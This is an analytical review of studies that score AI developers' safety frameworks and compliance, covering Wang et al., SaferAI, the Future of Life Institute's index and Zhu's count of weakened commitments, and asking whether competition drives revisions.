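Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring compliance. Two of them independently scored all 16 signatories on each of 30 indicators, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The two scorers agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

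Average scores varied widely between commitments. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-made sound and images, partly because those that make neither received full marks. They did worst on protecting model weights, for which Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The two figures differ only because the detailed scores give Palantir, a data analysis company, full marks, while the text lists it among eleven companies with zero.

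A company that scored zero on weight security may still have protected its weights. The White House text required public reports on models but not on security, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security secret. High scores can also mislead. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming at the end of a year in which it squeezed the tests of GPT-4o into one week. The indicators cover who did the testing and which dangers they looked for, but not how much time they had.

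The study scored each company only once, before most of the late safety reports of 2025, so it cannot show whether compliance was getting better or worse.

### How much do the frameworks promise?

Stelling and colleagues scored the text of the twelve published frameworks, not the companies' conduct. They based their 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results. Wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34%, OpenAI second at 33% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

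Companies could score much higher by adopting the best provisions from each other's frameworks. A framework that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%.

The 54% may be harder to reach than it looks. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers has the best score. Such a company can more easily promise strict measures for dangerous models because it may never build one.

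The method's main weakness is that it gives more credit for having a rule than for the rule's quality. A company can earn marks for setting a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, a flaw critics saw in xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty. Stelling and colleagues disclose that most of them worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

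A company's scores for promises and for conduct can differ widely. This study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

### When a score falls but the company has not changed

SaferAI graded six companies out of 5 in its first round of ratings, which Chow (2024) reported for TIME on 2 October 2024 in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*. Anthropic received 2.2, or "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", Meta and Mistral "very weak", and xAI got 0. A company needed more than 4 to count as strong, according to SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*.

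In the second round, in July 2025, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic had fallen nine points from its earlier score of 2.2, which is equivalent to 44%, and Google DeepMind had also fallen. Meta had risen from 14% and xAI from 0%, after both published their first frameworks between the two rounds.

TIME attributed Anthropic's fall partly to the company's last-minute change to its insider-threat rules in May 2025. (TIME reported that Anthropic had removed its commitments on insiders, but the company had narrowed them.) All three revisions described earlier took place between the two ratings, so the fall cannot be attributed to any one of them. SaferAI had also made its method more detailed, which it said explained some of the differences.

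The change of method may have affected the scores a great deal. Stelling and colleagues explain that the first ratings drew on everything a company had published, including research papers and system cards, while their own scores cover only the frameworks. Their scores are within two points of the July ratings for all five companies, so SaferAI was probably already rating only the frameworks by July.

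A hypothetical company regularly asks experts to search its models for unexpected dangers, and describes this work in a research paper but not in its framework. Under the first method, which counts research papers, it scores 60% for identifying risks and 40% in each of the other three areas, an average of 45%. When the assessors stop counting research papers, its score for identifying risks drops to 20% and its average to 35%, although neither its work nor its documents have changed.

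If the company also weakened its security promise, and its score for reducing risks fell from 40% to 36% as a result, its total would be 34%. Someone comparing the two ratings would see a drop of eleven points, although the company's own actions caused only one point of it.

Anthropic's score fell from 35% in July 2025 to 34% in Stelling and colleagues' paper, although the company had not revised its framework in between. The researchers had probably adjusted some marks to make their scoring consistent across companies. To measure a change in a framework, they would have to score its old and new versions by the same criteria.

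A company's rank can also fall while its score stays the same, simply because a rival improves.

### Better grades, weaker pledges

The longest series of scores comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI. Outside experts give each company a letter grade in six areas, and the institute averages the grades. The first edition, *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered six companies. The fourth, in July 2026, covered nine and used seven reviewers and 37 indicators. TIME and Fortune (2025) reported on the two editions in between.

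| Company | Overall, Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 | Framework, Dec 2024 | Framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C | D- | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C | D- | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ | F | C- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F | F | D |

OpenAI's grade may not have dropped in 2026, because the Future of Life Institute lists the company's score of 2.28 as a C in one place and a C+ in another.

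All five companies had better grades for their frameworks in 2026 than in 2024, although the reviewers said that four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or voided pledges to pause. A framework contains many provisions, so new reports or clearer responsibilities can outweigh a lost pledge. The reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the lost pledges counted.

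The finding about the four companies is also less systematic than the grades, because none of the indicators tracks changes to a promise. It comes from reviewers' written comments, and the report attributes the points about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a single reviewer. The case against Anthropic is well documented, but the one against OpenAI is weaker because its 2025 framework added a clearer rule for halting development of Critical models as well as a competitor clause.

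The grades also do not independently confirm SaferAI's results. The institute's own reviewers did the grading, but they used SaferAI's indicators and much of SaferAI's evidence to assess the frameworks.

The grades also go out of date quickly. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with a framework that had "quantitative thresholds". xAI's version without those thresholds took effect on 30 June 2026, after the 3 June cutoff for evidence in the institute's 2026 edition.

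### The bias towards what companies publish

All these studies rely mainly on documents that companies chose to release. Wang and colleagues give no points to a company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it, and full marks to one that describes good security but neglects it. Stelling and colleagues' study and The Midas Project's review have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are true.

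The bias can also create a false trend. Laws in California and the European Union now encourage companies to write fuller frameworks. Scores may therefore rise because companies employ more policy writers, even if they test their models no better than before.

The institute tries to fill the gaps with a survey, but only five of the nine companies answered in 2026. xAI did not answer, for the first time since the first edition, and its overall grade fell to an F. The missing response may have contributed to the lower grade. A new indicator on serious incidents may have too, since the reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

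Mistral, which came last, objected to the whole approach. It told Axios that the index penalises developers that release their models' weights (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Businesses that use Mistral's models decide how to adapt them and can add the safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that letting a few companies decide privately what is safe is risky, and that open models allow independent scrutiny.

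Open weights explain only part of Mistral's low score. One indicator rewards companies for preventing customers from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, which is hardly possible once anyone can download the weights. But Mistral could still publish a framework, test its models for dangerous abilities before release and protect whistleblowers. Alibaba and Z.ai have also released the weights of many of their models, and their scores were more than twice Mistral's.

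### Counting changes one by one

For *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks that he could still find. He compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment, and recorded whether each commitment had become stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or stayed the same. For example, he recorded a commitment as weaker when Microsoft changed a discussion of its framework from every six months to at least every twelve months.

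Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. The share falls to about 48% if the 173 commitments that the companies added are included, though some of these may require little. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

Zhu then checked whether companies had told readers about the changes. For 64% of the changes in revisions that came with some public explanation, the explanation did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, it gave no indication at all. The change and its direction were unclear for 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. In September 2025, for instance, Google DeepMind dropped the example of a doubling in speed from its threshold for AI research, while announcing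 that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Zhu also found that companies had replaced files without changing their version numbers. In a copy dated 28 March 2025, Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the scope of its framework, so the framework covered only models that exceeded the most capable ones, not those that equalled them. The Seoul commitments cover both. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025.

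The biggest weakness of the study is that no second person coded the changes. Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first coding and the checks, including for Anthropic's own framework. Zhu settled the disputed cases using rules he had written. Agreement between the models was high on whether a commitment had become weaker, but lower on whether a company had announced it. Zhu also left several revisions out of the main count, including Anthropic's from March and May 2025.

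### Is there a link to competition?

None of these studies tests whether competition caused companies to weaken their promises. Zhu says his figures do not reveal motives. The Future of Life Institute assumes that competition may reward profit over safety, and publishes its grades to create pressure for safety.

The frameworks themselves provide some evidence, most directly in their competitor clauses. Stelling and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's September 2025 version, unlike the previous one, allows the company to consider how little risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Rivals can therefore influence a decision under the new rule, but this doesn't show that pressure from them led Google DeepMind to write it.

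*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which participants could develop a technology safely or take a faster, riskier route. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to take the risk. If companies behaved the same way, those that were behind would have weakened their safety commitments the most.

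Zhu's counts, grouped by company, do not fit that prediction well.

| Company | Revisions compared | Existing commitments changed | Weakened, removed or moved | Share | Commitments added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 32 | 30 | 94% | 10 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 117 | 103 | 88% | 48 |
| Naver | 1 | 15 | 11 | 73% | 9 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 13 | 9 | 69% | 8 |
| xAI | 4 | 66 | 43 | 65% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 39 | 23 | 59% | 19 |
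| Meta | 1 | 24 | 11 | 46% | 57 |

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leaders, loosened the highest shares of the commitments they changed, and Meta, which was trying to catch up, loosened the lowest. Leaders may also feel competitive pressure, because they could lose their lead. But OpenAI and Anthropic also wrote two of the earliest frameworks, before anyone knew which promises were workable, so they may have had more to correct. Naver, which is not close to the frontier, also loosened most of the commitments it changed, though the number is small. This suggests that companies tend to loosen their first framework even when they are not in a close race.

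A proper test of whether competition matters would compare the dates of revisions with the dates of rivals' releases. If it does matter, revisions that weaken a framework should follow rivals' releases more often than revisions that strengthen it do. Researchers would need every version of every framework, including files replaced without notice, and coders who classified the revisions without knowing the company or date. Because releases are frequent, researchers would have to decide in advance which ones counted as major. They would also have to account for the company's own next release, new laws and changes of government.

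No published study appears to have compared the timing of revisions with rivals' major releases. Zhu's dated versions and codes provide about half of what is needed, but he did not compare them with release dates. There may also be too few revisions for a clear answer, since Zhu lists only 19 pairs of consecutive numbered or dated versions. If a day picked at random had an even chance of falling within a month after a rival's major release, at least 14 of the 19 revisions would have to fall in such a month before chance became an unlikely explanation.

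Publication dates are also a poor guide to when a company made a decision. Anthropic's staff were discussing something like version 3.0 of its policy about 13 months before it was published. A rival's release could have influenced them at any point in that period, and only internal drafts and board papers would show when.
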